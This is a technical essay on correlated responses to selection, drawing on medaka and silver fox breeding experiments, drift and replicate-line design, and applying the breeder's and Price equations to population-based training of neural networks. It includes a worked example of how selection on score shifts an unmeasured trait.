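Le Rouzic and colleagues estimated the G matrix from the Control line and the generations before the split, so the estimate used none of the fish whose response they were forecasting. Heritability was 0.30 for length and 0.46 for maturity, with a genetic correlation of +0.87. They then used Lande's equation to calculate the forecasts in the table.

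| Line | Length, forecast | Length, observed | Maturity, forecast | Maturity, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Longer | About 1 mm longer than Control | Earlier | Later |
| Small | Shorter | Same as Control | Slightly later | Slightly earlier |

Length changed much less than predicted. Relative to the Control line, the selection differential was +1.37 mm per generation in the Large line and −1.74 mm in the Small line. If we ignore selection on maturity, a heritability of 0.30 would make fish roughly 2.5 mm longer in the Large line and 3.1 mm shorter in the Small line after six generations. The Large line gained only 1 mm, all of it in the first two generations. Its realised heritability, the response divided by the selection differential, was 0.06. The Small line's was slightly below zero.

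The reversal in maturity is less certain than the shortfall in length. Renneville and colleagues found significantly later maturity in the Large line only after adjusting for other variables. The raw difference from the Control line was close to zero, and the Small line showed no significant change.

Le Rouzic and colleagues also checked how much of the change could be due to drift, the random change in a trait's average that occurs because only a few animals become parents. They simulated breeding values through the real pedigree without selection, and only length in the Large line moved outside the range that covered 95% of the simulations. The changes in maturity could therefore be due to chance. But drift could not account for the gap between forecast and outcome, which was clear in the Large line and borderline in the Small line.

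The team considered 13 possible explanations for an asymmetric response, including maternal effects, inbreeding and natural selection, and found none convincing. For example, fish in the Large line grew up among larger siblings, and stronger competition might have limited their growth. But when other researchers raised later generations in individual tanks, the difference between the lines was no greater.

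The estimated heritable variance fell substantially when the team left the Control fish out of the analysis, so a G matrix from the Control line may have been wrong for the selected lines. The Small line was also hard to forecast. With a genetic correlation of 0.87, only 1 − 0.87², or 24%, of the heritable variance in length is independent of maturity, so there was little heritable variation for being both short and early to mature. Lande's equation allows for this, but its forecast for the Small line is the difference between two opposing terms, and a modest error in either can change it considerably. Other fish, such as Atlantic silversides, have responded to selection on size in both directions, but the only other experiment that probably selected on maturity as well, in zebrafish, also gave a complex and asymmetric response.

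### How to tell a correlated response from drift

The Control line served the same purpose as Minnesota's unselected Holsteins. In the third medaka generation, the share of mature fish dropped from 95% to 75% in all three lines, then recovered to 90% in the next generation. Without the Control line, the drop could have looked like a response to selection.

But the control line drifts too, so researchers also need replicate lines. Each generation of drift adds about σ_A²/N_e to the variance of a line's mean. N_e is the effective population size, the number of parents in an idealised population that would drift at the same rate. For medaka length, σ_A² was about 0.86 mm² and N_e about 25. After six generations, the variance is 6 × 0.86/25 = 0.21 mm², so the standard deviation is 0.45 mm for one line and 0.64 mm for the difference between two. A gap of 1 mm between one selected line and one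 control line is therefore weak evidence by itself. (The pedigree test is more sensitive because it compares a line with its own starting point.) With four pairs of lines, the standard deviation of the average gap would fall to 0.32 mm, and a gap of 1 mm would be hard to attribute to chance.

Replicates matter even more for correlated responses because drift also moves genetically correlated traits together. If a line drifts towards greater length, its maturity will tend to change in the direction of the genetic correlation. So when two traits change together in a single line, that doesn't show that selection on one caused the change in the other. If selection did cause it, the second trait should change in the same direction in most replicates. When the forecast gives the direction in advance, the probability that all six of six lines match it by chance is 1 in 64.

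Selecting in both directions makes the difference between lines larger and cancels environmental changes that affect both. But without a control line, it can hide an asymmetry in how the two lines responded. *Ecosystem consequences of multi-trait response to environmental changes in Japanese medaka* compares only the two selected lines, and reports that fish from the Small line were 5.5% shorter and had three times the odds of being mature. Almost all of the difference in length came from the Large line, which is apparent only when the selected lines are compared with the Control line.

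Breeders can also calculate a genetic correlation from the responses themselves, known as the realised genetic correlation. They select one line on X and another on Y. In the line selected on X, each unit of change in X should bring a change of r_A σ_AY/σ_AX in Y, which is the slope used earlier to derive the correlated response. In the line selected on Y, each unit of change in Y should bring a change of r_A σ_AX/σ_AY in X. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the standard deviations:

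r_A² = (CR_Y/R_X) × (CR_X/R_Y)

With the G matrix from the earlier example (36 for X, 9 for Y and −7.2 for the covariance), the ratios are −0.2 and −0.8. Their product is 0.16, which has a square root of 0.4, and r_A takes the sign the ratios share, so it is −0.4. If the ratios have opposite signs, or their product exceeds one, no single genetic correlation fits both lines. The medaka experiment can't provide this estimate because both traits were under selection in every line.

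All of these designs would work for PBT. An engineer could repeat a run several times from the same starting networks and add control runs in which the program chooses at random which networks to copy.

### Tame foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness to study domestication, especially how wolves became dogs. His student Lyudmila Trut later led the experiment, which was still running when Dugatkin (2018) reviewed it in *The silver fox domestication experiment*. It started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. About 5% of males and 20% of females became parents in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. If tameness is roughly normally distributed, these shares correspond to selection intensities of 2.06 and 1.40, or 1.73 on average.

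In the usual account, the foxes craved human attention within ten generations, and some had floppy ears, turned-up tails and white patches. Shorter, wider faces appeared later. Many domesticated animals have similar traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev proposed that selection on behaviour had produced these traits, which would make them correlated responses.

Lord, Larson and colleagues dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). The founders descended from foxes that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred since the late 1800s. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. One study tested 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all carried Canadian mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring. The Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly. Some had white patches, which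 the farmers deliberately selected for, and a few had floppy ears as adults.

Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it meets three conditions. It must appear or rise rapidly when selection for tameness begins, it must be significantly more common in selected animals, and tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. They found no trait that met all three. The table gives the frequencies they collected from earlier publications, which did not report statistical significance.

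| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The evidence therefore differs greatly between traits. White patches and curled tails were about ten times as common in the selected foxes, but floppy ears were rare in both groups and hardly more common in the selected one. Lord and colleagues found only anecdotal reports of skull changes, and measurements of skull shape did not distinguish the selected foxes from the other group.

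Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, rejected this evaluation. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020), in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, answered that the syndrome is an attractive hypothesis in need of evidence. Wright, Henriksen and Johnsson (2020), in *Defining the domestication syndrome*, accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins and agreed that there is little evidence that pleiotropy causes the syndrome. But they considered the three conditions too strict and defended a syndrome with a small core of traits. In response, Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, pointed out that researchers have rarely defined how much two equally separated populations would differ without domestication.

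The Canadian origins weaken the popular story that tameness created new traits, but they don't rule out a correlated response, because the breeding equations forecast a change in the frequency of gene variants that are already present. The condition about individuals isn't decisive either, because environmental effects can hide a genetic correlation. A better test would be whether the relatives of tame foxes are more likely to have white patches.

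Drift is a more serious problem for the correlated-response explanation. The population went through at least three founding events, in Canada, on import to Russia and at the start of the experiment. Lord and colleagues conclude that chance alone could explain even large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes. Outbreeding with foxes from other farms probably reduced drift. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* compared the tame foxes with a strain selected for aggression and found that both had kept significant genetic diversity after more than 40 generations. Of 48,294 variable sites in the genome, 68 differed significantly in frequency between the strains, and three of those lay in a region already linked to behaviour. This supports a genetic basis for the behaviour but does not connect it to coats or tails. Belyaev's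 team could see the white patches and may have unknowingly favoured foxes that had them.

Defenders of the correlated-response explanation cite a repeat of the experiment in rats. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that selecting wild-caught rats for tameness also changed their physiology and neurochemistry. But when researchers crossed rats from the selected lines, white spotting and tameness were not inherited together, though they should have been if the same genes caused both.

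Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, describe a similar result in chickens. In the second generation of a cross between populations, several domestication traits mapped to the same parts of the genome. After more generations of recombination, the traits were found to depend on separate genes that lay close together. A correlated response can therefore be real without pleiotropy, and linkage between neighboring genes is likely to matter more in small populations.

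The hypothesis in the paper's title is that selection for tameness alters neural crest cells, embryonic cells that give rise to pigment cells, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands. Johnsson and colleagues note that the evidence for it from a 2018 scan of the fox genome consisted of a few genes that are also active in many other tissues.

### Why forecasts get worse over time

As selection shifts the frequencies of gene variants, the covariance between traits can change much faster than their variances. A hypothetical population with two genes shows why. Each copy of variant A or variant B raises X by one unit, but A also raises Y by one unit, while B lowers it by one. Each variant adds 2p(1 − p) to the variance of X, where p is its frequency. A adds its amount to the covariance as well, while B subtracts its amount. Selection on X acts equally strongly on both variants.

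| Selection on X | Frequency of A | Frequency of B | Heritable variance of X | Covariance of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | +0.18 |
| A little upward | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| Further upward | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| A little downward | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.72 | +0.24 |
| Further downward | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.43 | +0.21 |

After prolonged upward selection, the variance of X has returned to its initial value, but the covariance has changed sign, so Y at first rises with X and later falls. A breeder who monitored only X would see steady progress and miss the reversal in Y. Downward selection keeps the covariance positive, so the correlated responses are asymmetric. Bohren, Hill and Robertson showed in 1966 that such asymmetry should be common, especially when some genes contribute negatively to the covariance and their variants are not at a frequency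 of one half.

In the same year, *Genetic Correlation and Response to Selection in Simulated Populations* (Parker, 1966) tested the formula on a computer with 48 parents per generation and 48 genes per trait. When gene effects simply added up, the correlated response agreed closely with the forecast. The genetic correlation stayed near its initial level when half of the offspring became parents, but fell when only a fifth did. When one variant of each gene completely masked the other, upward and downward responses were similar for a few generations and then became distinctly asymmetric. Parker started every variant at a frequency of 0.5, which favours symmetry. Estimates of the genetic correlation from parents and offspring fluctuated markedly around the true value, so a breeder with a population this small would often have based the forecast on an inaccurate estimate.

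Chance makes the problem worse because, in the two-gene example, selection on X favors A and B equally. The small upward step in the table raises the mean of X by 0.35 and that of Y by 0.05. If sampling of parents happens to add 0.05 to the frequency of A and subtract 0.05 from that of B, X is unaffected but Y gains another 0.2, four times the forecast change. The opposite accident would make Y fall. Replicate lines can therefore be close in the selected trait but differ in the other. Gromko argued in 1995 that pleiotropy and sampling interact to make correlated responses unpredictable.

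The relationship between genes and traits may also be nonlinear. Suppose that Y always equals the square of X. While X averages −1, raising it lowers Y, but once X passes zero, raising it raises Y. A G matrix measured at the start captures only the local slope. Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad (2022), in *A method to predict the response to directional selection using a Kalman filter*, note that with nonlinear maps the G matrix can change within a few generations. The resulting errors often don't average out, so a forecast can be wrong in the same direction generation after generation.

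The effect of selection also depends on the environment. *Selection for small body size favours contrasting sex-specific life histories* followed later generations of the medaka lines to 180 days of age. Among adult females, selection for size affected growth only when food was scarce.

Forecasts of the direction of change, or of its size over a few generations, are therefore more trustworthy than forecasts of the total change after many generations. They are most reliable when the breeder selects on one trait, many genes of small effect influence both traits, and the genetic correlation is strong and well measured. Forecasts based on a weak correlation are riskier because the correlation may be the sum of large positive and negative contributions, as in the two-gene example.

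In *Learning from your mistakes*, Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad use the persistence of the errors to improve the forecast. They add a bias term to the breeder's equation and update it each generation with a Kalman filter, a method that weighs a model's prediction against noisy measurements. They tested the corrected forecast on data from selection on fruit fly wings and on 32 tooth simulations, each with 600 individuals and 30 generations, in which a model of development turned genes into tooth shapes. It outperformed the breeder's equation, particularly when the analysis omitted a selected trait or used a poor estimate of heritable variance. The correction needs no new genetic measurements, but it does need the trait's average in past generations, so it can't improve the forecast for a trait that nobody has been measuring.

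## The 2017 population-based training experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested population-based training (PBT) in 2017 on video games, translation and image generation. In PBT, a computer carries out every step of selection and inheritance and can log each one, whereas a medaka breeder has to infer from relatives how much of a fish's length is heritable.

### The algorithm

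PBT starts with networks that share one architecture but differ in their random initial weights and usually in their hyperparameters. Each network repeats four steps until training ends.

1. **Train.** Gradient descent adjusts the weights many times, each time by a small amount in the direction that improves a training objective. The hyperparameters control how it does so.
2. **Evaluate.** The program computes the network's task score, for example its average reward over the last ten games.
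3. **Exploit.** Once the network has trained for long enough since its last change, the program compares its score with those of other networks. If it does badly, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one.
4. **Explore.** The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, or draws a new value from the original range.

The task score can differ from the training objective. This is useful when gradient descent can't optimise the score directly, as with BLEU, which rates a translation by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. Jaderberg and colleagues require only that the score and the objective be correlated.

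They used three rules for deciding when to copy:

- **Truncation.** A network in the bottom 20% copies a random network from the top 20%.
- **T-test.** A network picks another at random and copies it only if the other's last ten rewards are higher by a statistically significant margin.
- **Binary tournament.** A network picks another at random and copies it if the other's score is higher.

The t-test guards against copying a network that was merely lucky. Truncation worked slightly better than the tournament for image generation.

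A toy problem in the paper shows why copying helps. Two networks each have two weights, θ₀ and θ₁, which start at 0.9, and the task score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²). One network's hyperparameters let it shrink only θ₀, and the other's let it shrink only θ₁. Trained separately, each ends with one weight at zero and the other still at 0.9, for a score of about 0.4. With PBT, the weaker network copies the stronger one every four steps, and the pair reaches the maximum score of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from copying, and perturbing the hyperparameters adds a little.

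### How PBT maps onto breeding

| Breeding | PBT |
|---|---|
| Individual | One network, with its weights and hyperparameters |
| Selected trait | Task score |
| Parent | The network that the program copies |
| Inheritance | A full copy of one parent's weights and hyperparameters |
| Mutation | Random changes to the copied hyperparameters |
| Generation | The training between two rounds of copying |
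| Growth and experience | Gradient training, whose effects the copy inherits |
| Recombination | None |

Frank pointed out the biggest departure from breeding, which is that a copy inherits what its parent learned. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals pass on what they acquire during life, and computer scientists call algorithms that work this way Lamarckian. Jaderberg and colleagues use the term for some earlier methods in which networks inherit weights while their hyperparameters evolve. Bai and Cheng (2024) apply the idea to PBT itself in *Generalized Population-Based Training for Hyperparameter Optimization in Reinforcement Learning*.

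Generations also overlap, because each network reaches its next comparison at its own pace. The translation networks trained for 400,000 steps with a comparison every 2,000, and the image generators trained for 1,000,000 steps with a comparison every 5,000. Both therefore went through 200 rounds of comparison, while the breeder's equation is reliable for only a few generations.

Each round applies weaker selection than a round of cattle breeding. If scores are normally distributed and every network takes part at once, the top 20% average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom 20% average 1.40 below it. Replacing the bottom fifth with copies from the top fifth therefore raises the mean by 0.2 × 2.80, or 0.56 standard deviations. By comparison, a breeder who keeps only the top 20% gets a selection intensity of 1.40.

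Mutation in PBT has a slight downward bias. One increase and one decrease multiply a hyperparameter by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so without selection a learning rate would typically halve after 34 perturbations. Learning rates fell in several of the 2017 runs. The bias cannot explain the decline in the image generators, because their learning rates were multiplied by 2 or 0.5, which cancel exactly.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for the image generators and for the Atari networks. In each, all the final networks descended from a single initial network, although some other lineages survived for a long time. They attribute the single ancestor to the greedy copying rule, under which the number of surviving founders can only fall.

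Chance alone could have left a single surviving founder. If truncation is applied to 45 networks whose scores are pure noise, a given pair of networks shares a parent in any round with a probability of about 0.013. The whole population would then trace back to one ancestor after about 150 rounds on average, and the image run lasted 200. A single surviving founder is therefore weak evidence that the founder was better than the others, and its quirks could have spread by drift.

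### Results on the task score

The researchers compared PBT with random search, which trains the same number of networks with random hyperparameters and never copies any. The table gives the score of the best network as a percentage of human performance.

| Task | Networks | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 three-dimensional levels | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 video games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
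| StarCraft II, 6 small strategy tasks | 30 | 36% | 39% |

PBT scored higher on 12 of the 15 DeepMind Lab levels, tied on one and was slightly lower on two. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, PBT scored 9,001 with 80 networks, compared with 6,506 for random search, but with ten networks it scored 5,509, compared with 5,635. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and often poorer results, and that 20 to 40 networks were enough for consistent gains.

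To find out which part of inheritance mattered, Jaderberg et al. ran PBT with 20 networks on four DeepMind Lab levels, copying only the weights in some runs and only the hyperparameters in others. Averaged over the four levels, full PBT scored 68, random search 58, weights-only copying 55 and hyperparameters-only copying 43. Weights-only copying beat random search on two levels and lost on the other two. The paper credits copying weights with some improvement by itself, but these figures make that improvement doubtful. They do support its main conclusion that combining the two works best.

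The hyperparameters also had to change during training. Networks trained with hyperparameters fixed at the values PBT had reached by the end of a run did not match full PBT. PBT's advantage in task score therefore came both from selection among networks and from better training of each network, and the comparison with random search does not separate these two effects.

### Second measures in translation and image generation

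In two of the experiments, the researchers selected on one score and reported another. This is the closest the 2017 paper comes to measuring a correlated response.

The translation experiment trained 32 networks to translate English into German. PBT selected networks by their BLEU score on a validation set of news articles, and the researchers then tested the result on articles from another year. The baseline was a network with carefully tuned settings.

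For image generation, the researchers used the Inception score, which is high when an image classifier labels each generated picture with high confidence and the pictures cover many categories. PBT selected on a version of the score computed with a small classifier trained on CIFAR, a collection of tiny photographs. The researchers reported the standard version, which uses a classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, and kept it out of selection so that PBT would not overfit to it.

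| Experiment | Score | Baseline | PBT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Validation BLEU (selected) | 23.71 | 24.23 | 0.52 |
| Translation | Test BLEU | 22.30 | 22.65 | 0.35 |
| Images | CIFAR Inception (selected) | 6.39 | 6.80 | 0.41 |
| Images | ImageNet Inception | 6.45 | 6.89 | 0.44 |

Both unselected scores rose, as the correlated-response formula would predict for a strong positive correlation. But each was closely related to the selected score. The two BLEU scores apply the same formula to different articles, and the two Inception scores apply the same formula with different classifiers. The increases are therefore little evidence of how selection affects traits less closely related to the selected score.

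The image experiment hints that even closely related scores can respond differently to selection. With the tournament rule, the selected score reached 6.77, which was 0.03 lower than under truncation, while the unselected score reached 6.74, which was 0.15 lower. With so few runs, this could be due to chance.

The gains also include the effect of better hyperparameters. In translation, PBT found a learning rate that started small, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed, along with dropout rates that rose, fell and rose again. (Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training to reduce overfitting.) This schedule could raise BLEU on any news article, even in a single network trained without a population. In Price equation terms, PBT changed the transmission term as well as adding a selection term, and the published figures show only the combined effect.

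Jaderberg and colleagues ran no controls with random copying. They also did not report any trait far removed from the task score, such as how often a translation dropped a negation or whether an image generator reproduced its training pictures. They did not report the second score of each parent and copy at the moment of copying, which would give the selection term, or how closely copies resembled their parents after further training, which would give something like a heritability. Anyone who saves the networks at each copying event could measure these afterwards, much as American breeders reconstructed the decline in fertility from old calving records.

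In a later experiment on more distantly related traits, Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (*Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, 2023) trained populations of 32 networks and replaced the bottom quarter with copies from the top quarter every two passes through the data. Image classifiers selected on accuracy alone had poor adversarial robustness, meaning accuracy on pictures altered slightly to mislead them. When the networks were selected on fairness alone, most were inaccurate.

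The second result has a simple explanation. One of the fairness measures is the gap between the average predictions for two groups, such as men and women, and a network that makes the same useless prediction for everyone has a gap of zero. The inherited hyperparameters included the weight on fairness in training, so selection could favour networks that were fairer by this measure but less accurate. The robustness result is harder to interpret because, without a control population, "poor" could mean either that selection lowered robustness or that it failed to raise it.

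Dushatskiy and colleagues also tried selecting on both objectives. Combining the two into a single number, as a selection index does, generally worked better than selecting on only one. Ranking networks by dominance worked better still. A network dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

### Capture the Flag

In its best-known use of PBT, DeepMind trained networks to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. *Science* published the work in 2019, and a preprint, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, describes the same experiment. A population of 30 networks played in teams of two, with and against each other, on randomly generated maps. On average, a team of two networks captured 16 more flags per game than a team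 of two humans.

The program selected on the estimated probability of winning. It periodically compared two networks, and if one was likely enough to lose to the other, it copied the other's weights and hyperparameters. Each copied hyperparameter then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% in either direction, and the network played at least 1,000 games before the next change.

A network also inherited its parent's internal rewards, which were the values assigned to 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Gradient training used these rewards to improve the network's play, so selection on winning could change what a network was trained to do. Over 450,000 games, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag doubled.

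The team also tracked behaviour that played no direct part in selection. They used an algorithm to sort two-second pieces of games into 32 kinds of behaviour. Early in training, the networks began waiting in the opponents' base for the opponents' flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again near the end, when the penalty for opponents' captures was also heavier. The networks' mix of behaviours was most similar to that of human players after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

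The networks were selected for winning throughout the run, but teammate-following rose and then fell. The two-gene example in the previous section has the same pattern, but the reversal here has more possible causes. The networks' opponents improved along with them, which changed the tactics that won games, and gradient training could have produced the reversal without any copying. Whatever the cause, a forecast based on behaviour early in the run would have predicted the wrong direction of change later on.

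### Variants and present uses

Much of the later work on PBT is aimed at making it less greedy. Bai and Cheng point out that copying the current leaders can eliminate networks that would have done better with more training. They list three variants: FIRE PBT, BG-PBT, and PB2, which replaces random perturbation with a statistical model of which hyperparameters work. Their own version pairs networks at random. The worse network in each pair copies the better one's weights and moves its hyperparameters towards those that seem to work better. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) is a more recent variant.

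*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports how well populations of eight networks, trained on one task after another, still did on a task after training on the next. This second measure is further from the task score than a new test set is. PBT's lead on it grew over twenty tasks. The eight networks shared the computing budget of one, so each made only an eighth of the usual updates. An ordinary network restricted to an eighth of the updates did not forget less, so the small number of updates does not explain the lead. PBT's population had the least diverse behaviour of the three population methods on six of eleven tasks.

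PBT has only recently reached large language models. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained four teachers that wrote programming problems and four students that solved them. All eight were small sets of weights added to one shared language model. Every ten updates, the program replaced the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered copies or mixtures of the best. Training used only programming problems, but the population averaged 38.2 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 34.1 for a single model that wrote and solved its own problems.

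Copying may have had little to do with this result, although it looks like a correlated response in a fairly distant trait. One teacher and one student, with no other models to copy, already did better than the single model on most tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the teacher and student roles was the main cause.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating selection in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained groups of eight language models on logic puzzles, using a program to check the answers and reward correct ones. One version copied weights but never changed a hyperparameter, so the models differed only through chance events in training. The table gives accuracy on test puzzles not used for selection, averaged over the last fifth of training.

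| Method | All eight models | Best on validation | Worst on validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 75.4% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Copying and mutation | 77.6% | 78.1% | 77.0% |

Copying raised the average to roughly the level of the best independently trained model and no further. Selection among clones has the same limit. Copying also shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 5.0 percentage points to 0.2. Mutation mattered much more when all the models started with badly chosen hyperparameters. The average was then 40.9% without copying, 70.1% with copying only and 76.4% with copying and mutation. The test score is again closely related to the score used for selection, and the comparison includes no other trait.

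Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, give PBT a mathematical theory that resembles population genetics. They assume a very large population and so much training between copies that the weights settle into a distribution that depends only on the hyperparameters, h. If selection and mutation are also weak, the share of networks with each setting, ρ(h), changes as follows:

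∂ρ/∂t = ρ(F − F̄) + (σ²/2)Δρ

F is the effective fitness of a setting, which averages over the weights that training tends to produce with it, and F̄ is its population average. The first term makes settings with above-average fitness more common. The second spreads the population out through mutations of size σ. Multiplying both sides by h and integrating gives the change in the average setting:

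d(mean h)/dt = Cov(F, h)

The mutation term drops out because increases and decreases cancel, leaving the selection term of the Price equation. Replacing h with the average value of an unmeasured trait at each setting gives that trait's correlated response, plus a mutation term if the relationship between the trait and the setting is curved. Borghi and colleagues do not take this step, but it follows from their equation.

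Under their assumption, a network would lose any quirk it had copied in its parent's weights before the next round, and only hyperparameters would pass traits on. In actual runs, some of what is copied in the weights seems to survive. In the 2017 experiment on DeepMind Lab, copying hyperparameters without weights gave the lowest average score, and Xu and colleagues likewise conclude that transferring trained weights contributes to PBT's gains. How much of an unmeasured trait survives the training between copies therefore has to be measured.

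## A worked example: forty networks and one unmeasured trait

Training between rounds complicates any forecast for PBT, so we begin with the copying step, when nothing else changes. We can estimate how far one round moves an unmeasured trait by applying the Price equation to the 2017 truncation rule. The calculation is our own and uses 40 networks, the number that Jaderberg and colleagues trained on DeepMind Lab.

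### One round of copying

Suppose the program compares all 40 networks at the same time, ranks them by task score, and replaces each of the bottom 8 with a copy of a random network from the top 8. The unmeasured trait is how often a network warns its user that it may be wrong. Its correlation with the score is −0.3, so networks with higher scores tend to warn less. Both are normally distributed, and we measure them in standard deviations from the population average.

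A network's fitness is the number of networks in the next population that continue from it or copy it. On average, the trait falls by 0.3 for each one-unit increase in the score, so each group's average trait is −0.3 times its average score.

| Group | Networks | Average fitness | Average score | Average trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 8 | 2 | +1.40 | −0.42 |
| Middle | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
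| Bottom fifth | 8 | 0 | −1.40 | +0.42 |

The selection term of the Price equation is the covariance of fitness with the trait. Both averages start at zero, so the covariance is simply the average of fitness times value:

change in score = (8 × 2 × 1.40)/40 = 0.56

change in trait = (8 × 2 × (−0.42))/40 = −0.17

The first figure is the same 0.2 × 2.80 as in the previous section. The second is the first multiplied by the correlation, −0.3. If the average network warned in 50% of cases, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, one round would lower the average to 48.3%. (The best 8 of exactly 40 networks average about 1.36 rather than 1.40, which makes the changes 0.54 and −0.16.)

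A copied network has every trait of its parent, so the trait's heritability is 1 at the moment of copying, and the correlation between observed score and trait can be used in place of the genetic correlation. A cattle breeder could not make this substitution, because part of the measured correlation in cattle comes from feed and other conditions that calves do not inherit.

How the correlation arose makes no difference. One network may warn less than another because of its random initial weights, its learning rate or the order in which it saw its training examples. All of these affect its weights, which are passed on to its copies. Luck can be heritable in the same way. Jaderberg and colleagues note that networks that were lucky in exploring a game quickly spread through the population. The copies of such a network start with what it learned from its lucky finds.

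### When the score is noisy

Luck during evaluation is different because it doesn't change the weights. Suppose half of the variance in observed scores comes from lasting differences between networks and half from chance, such as whether a network drew easy or hard games. The share due to lasting differences is the score's reliability, which takes the place of heritability in the breeder's equation.

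With a reliability of 0.5, the top 8 still average 1.40 when selected, and the selection term is still +0.56. Half of that advantage disappears when the program evaluates the population again, so the transmission term is −0.28 and the lasting gain is 0.28.

The effect on the trait depends on what the −0.3 refers to. If it is the correlation with the observed score, the trait still falls by 0.17, because the copies inherit the trait in full whether or not their parents deserved their scores. If it is the correlation with a network's lasting ability, noise dilutes it to −0.3 × √0.5 = −0.21, and the trait falls by 0.12. The correlated-response formula gives the same result, with 0.56 as the intensity, √0.5 as h_X and 1 as h_Y:

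0.56 × √0.5 × 1 × (−0.3) = −0.12

The same observed correlation therefore means a worse trade-off when the score is noisy. The trait falls by 0.17 in either case, but the population gains 0.56 with a perfect score and only 0.28 with the noisy one.

Averaging over more games makes a score more reliable. If one game has a reliability of 0.1, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.53, and the average of 512 has 0.98. The 2017 game experiments used ten, while *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* used 512. Borghi and colleagues tested the effect on 500 networks that learned to balance a pole on a cart, and found that averaging over more recent attempts made evaluations steadier and progress faster. The calculation implies that side effects speed up too. If a trait has a correlation of −0.3 with lasting ability, going from ten games to 512 increases the trait's fall per round from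 0.12 to 0.17.

Noise can also create a correlation that the copies do not inherit. If an engineer counts a network's warnings in the same ten games that determine its score, easy games may produce both high scores and few warnings. The copies will play other games, so this part of the correlation disappears, as the effect of good feed does in cattle. The engineer can avoid this by scoring the networks in one set of games and counting warnings in another, much as breeders measure the two traits in different relatives.

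### How far chance alone moves a trait

A trait with no connection to the score also changes in each round, because the 8 networks that the program deletes and the 8 that it adds rarely have exactly the same average. To find the size of this drift, write the change in the population's average as:

(sum over the 8 new copies − sum over the 8 deleted networks)/40

The 8 deleted networks have independent values, so the sum of those values has a variance of 8. The sum for the copies has a larger variance because the program picks parents at random and may pick the same one more than once. The 8 picks contribute 8 to the variance, and each of the 56 ordered pairs of picks adds 1/8, the chance that both picks choose the same parent, which gives 8 + 7 = 15. The two sums together have a variance of 23, so the standard deviation of the change is √23/40, or about 0.12.

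Drift in one round is therefore almost as large as the correlated response of 0.17. An uncorrelated trait will fall by 0.17 or more in about 8% of rounds, and a trait with a true correlation of −0.3 will rise about as often.

By measuring the trait in all 40 networks, the engineer could calculate the covariance for that round exactly, and the Price equation would account for the whole change. The engineer still would not know whether the same covariance would appear in another population. With 40 networks, an observed correlation of −0.3 is compatible with true values from about −0.56 to +0.01. The engineer would need about four independently initialised populations to have an 80% chance of detecting the response in the first round.

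Larger populations drift less. The standard deviation is √(3m − 1)/N, where N is the number of networks and m is a fifth of N, which gives 0.22 for ten networks and 0.04 for 400. Borghi and colleagues prove more generally, for a similar copying rule, that the random evolution of the population approaches a deterministic one as the number of networks grows and the intervals between copying events shrink. In their simulations, the distribution of hyperparameters became visibly smoother as they went from 1,000 networks to 100,000. Most PBT runs have between 8 and 80 networks, so drift is a serious concern.

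### Many rounds and one winning lineage

In the most favourable case, training gives the networks fresh differences before every round, always with the same correlation. The correlated response then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, k, while drift grows only in proportion to √k, because random changes in separate rounds partly cancel. After nine rounds, the response would be −1.5 and the drift 0.36, so the trend would be fairly clear even in a single run.

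This works only while variation lasts, and selection quickly uses it up. In the first round, the program replaces scores around −1.40 with scores around +1.40. Squaring removes the sign, so the average squared score remains 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

1 − 0.56² = 0.69

The score loses 31% of its variance in one round. By the same reasoning, the trait loses only about 3%, or slightly more once we include drift. But the covariance between the two also falls by 31%, so a second round without new variation moves the trait less than the first did.

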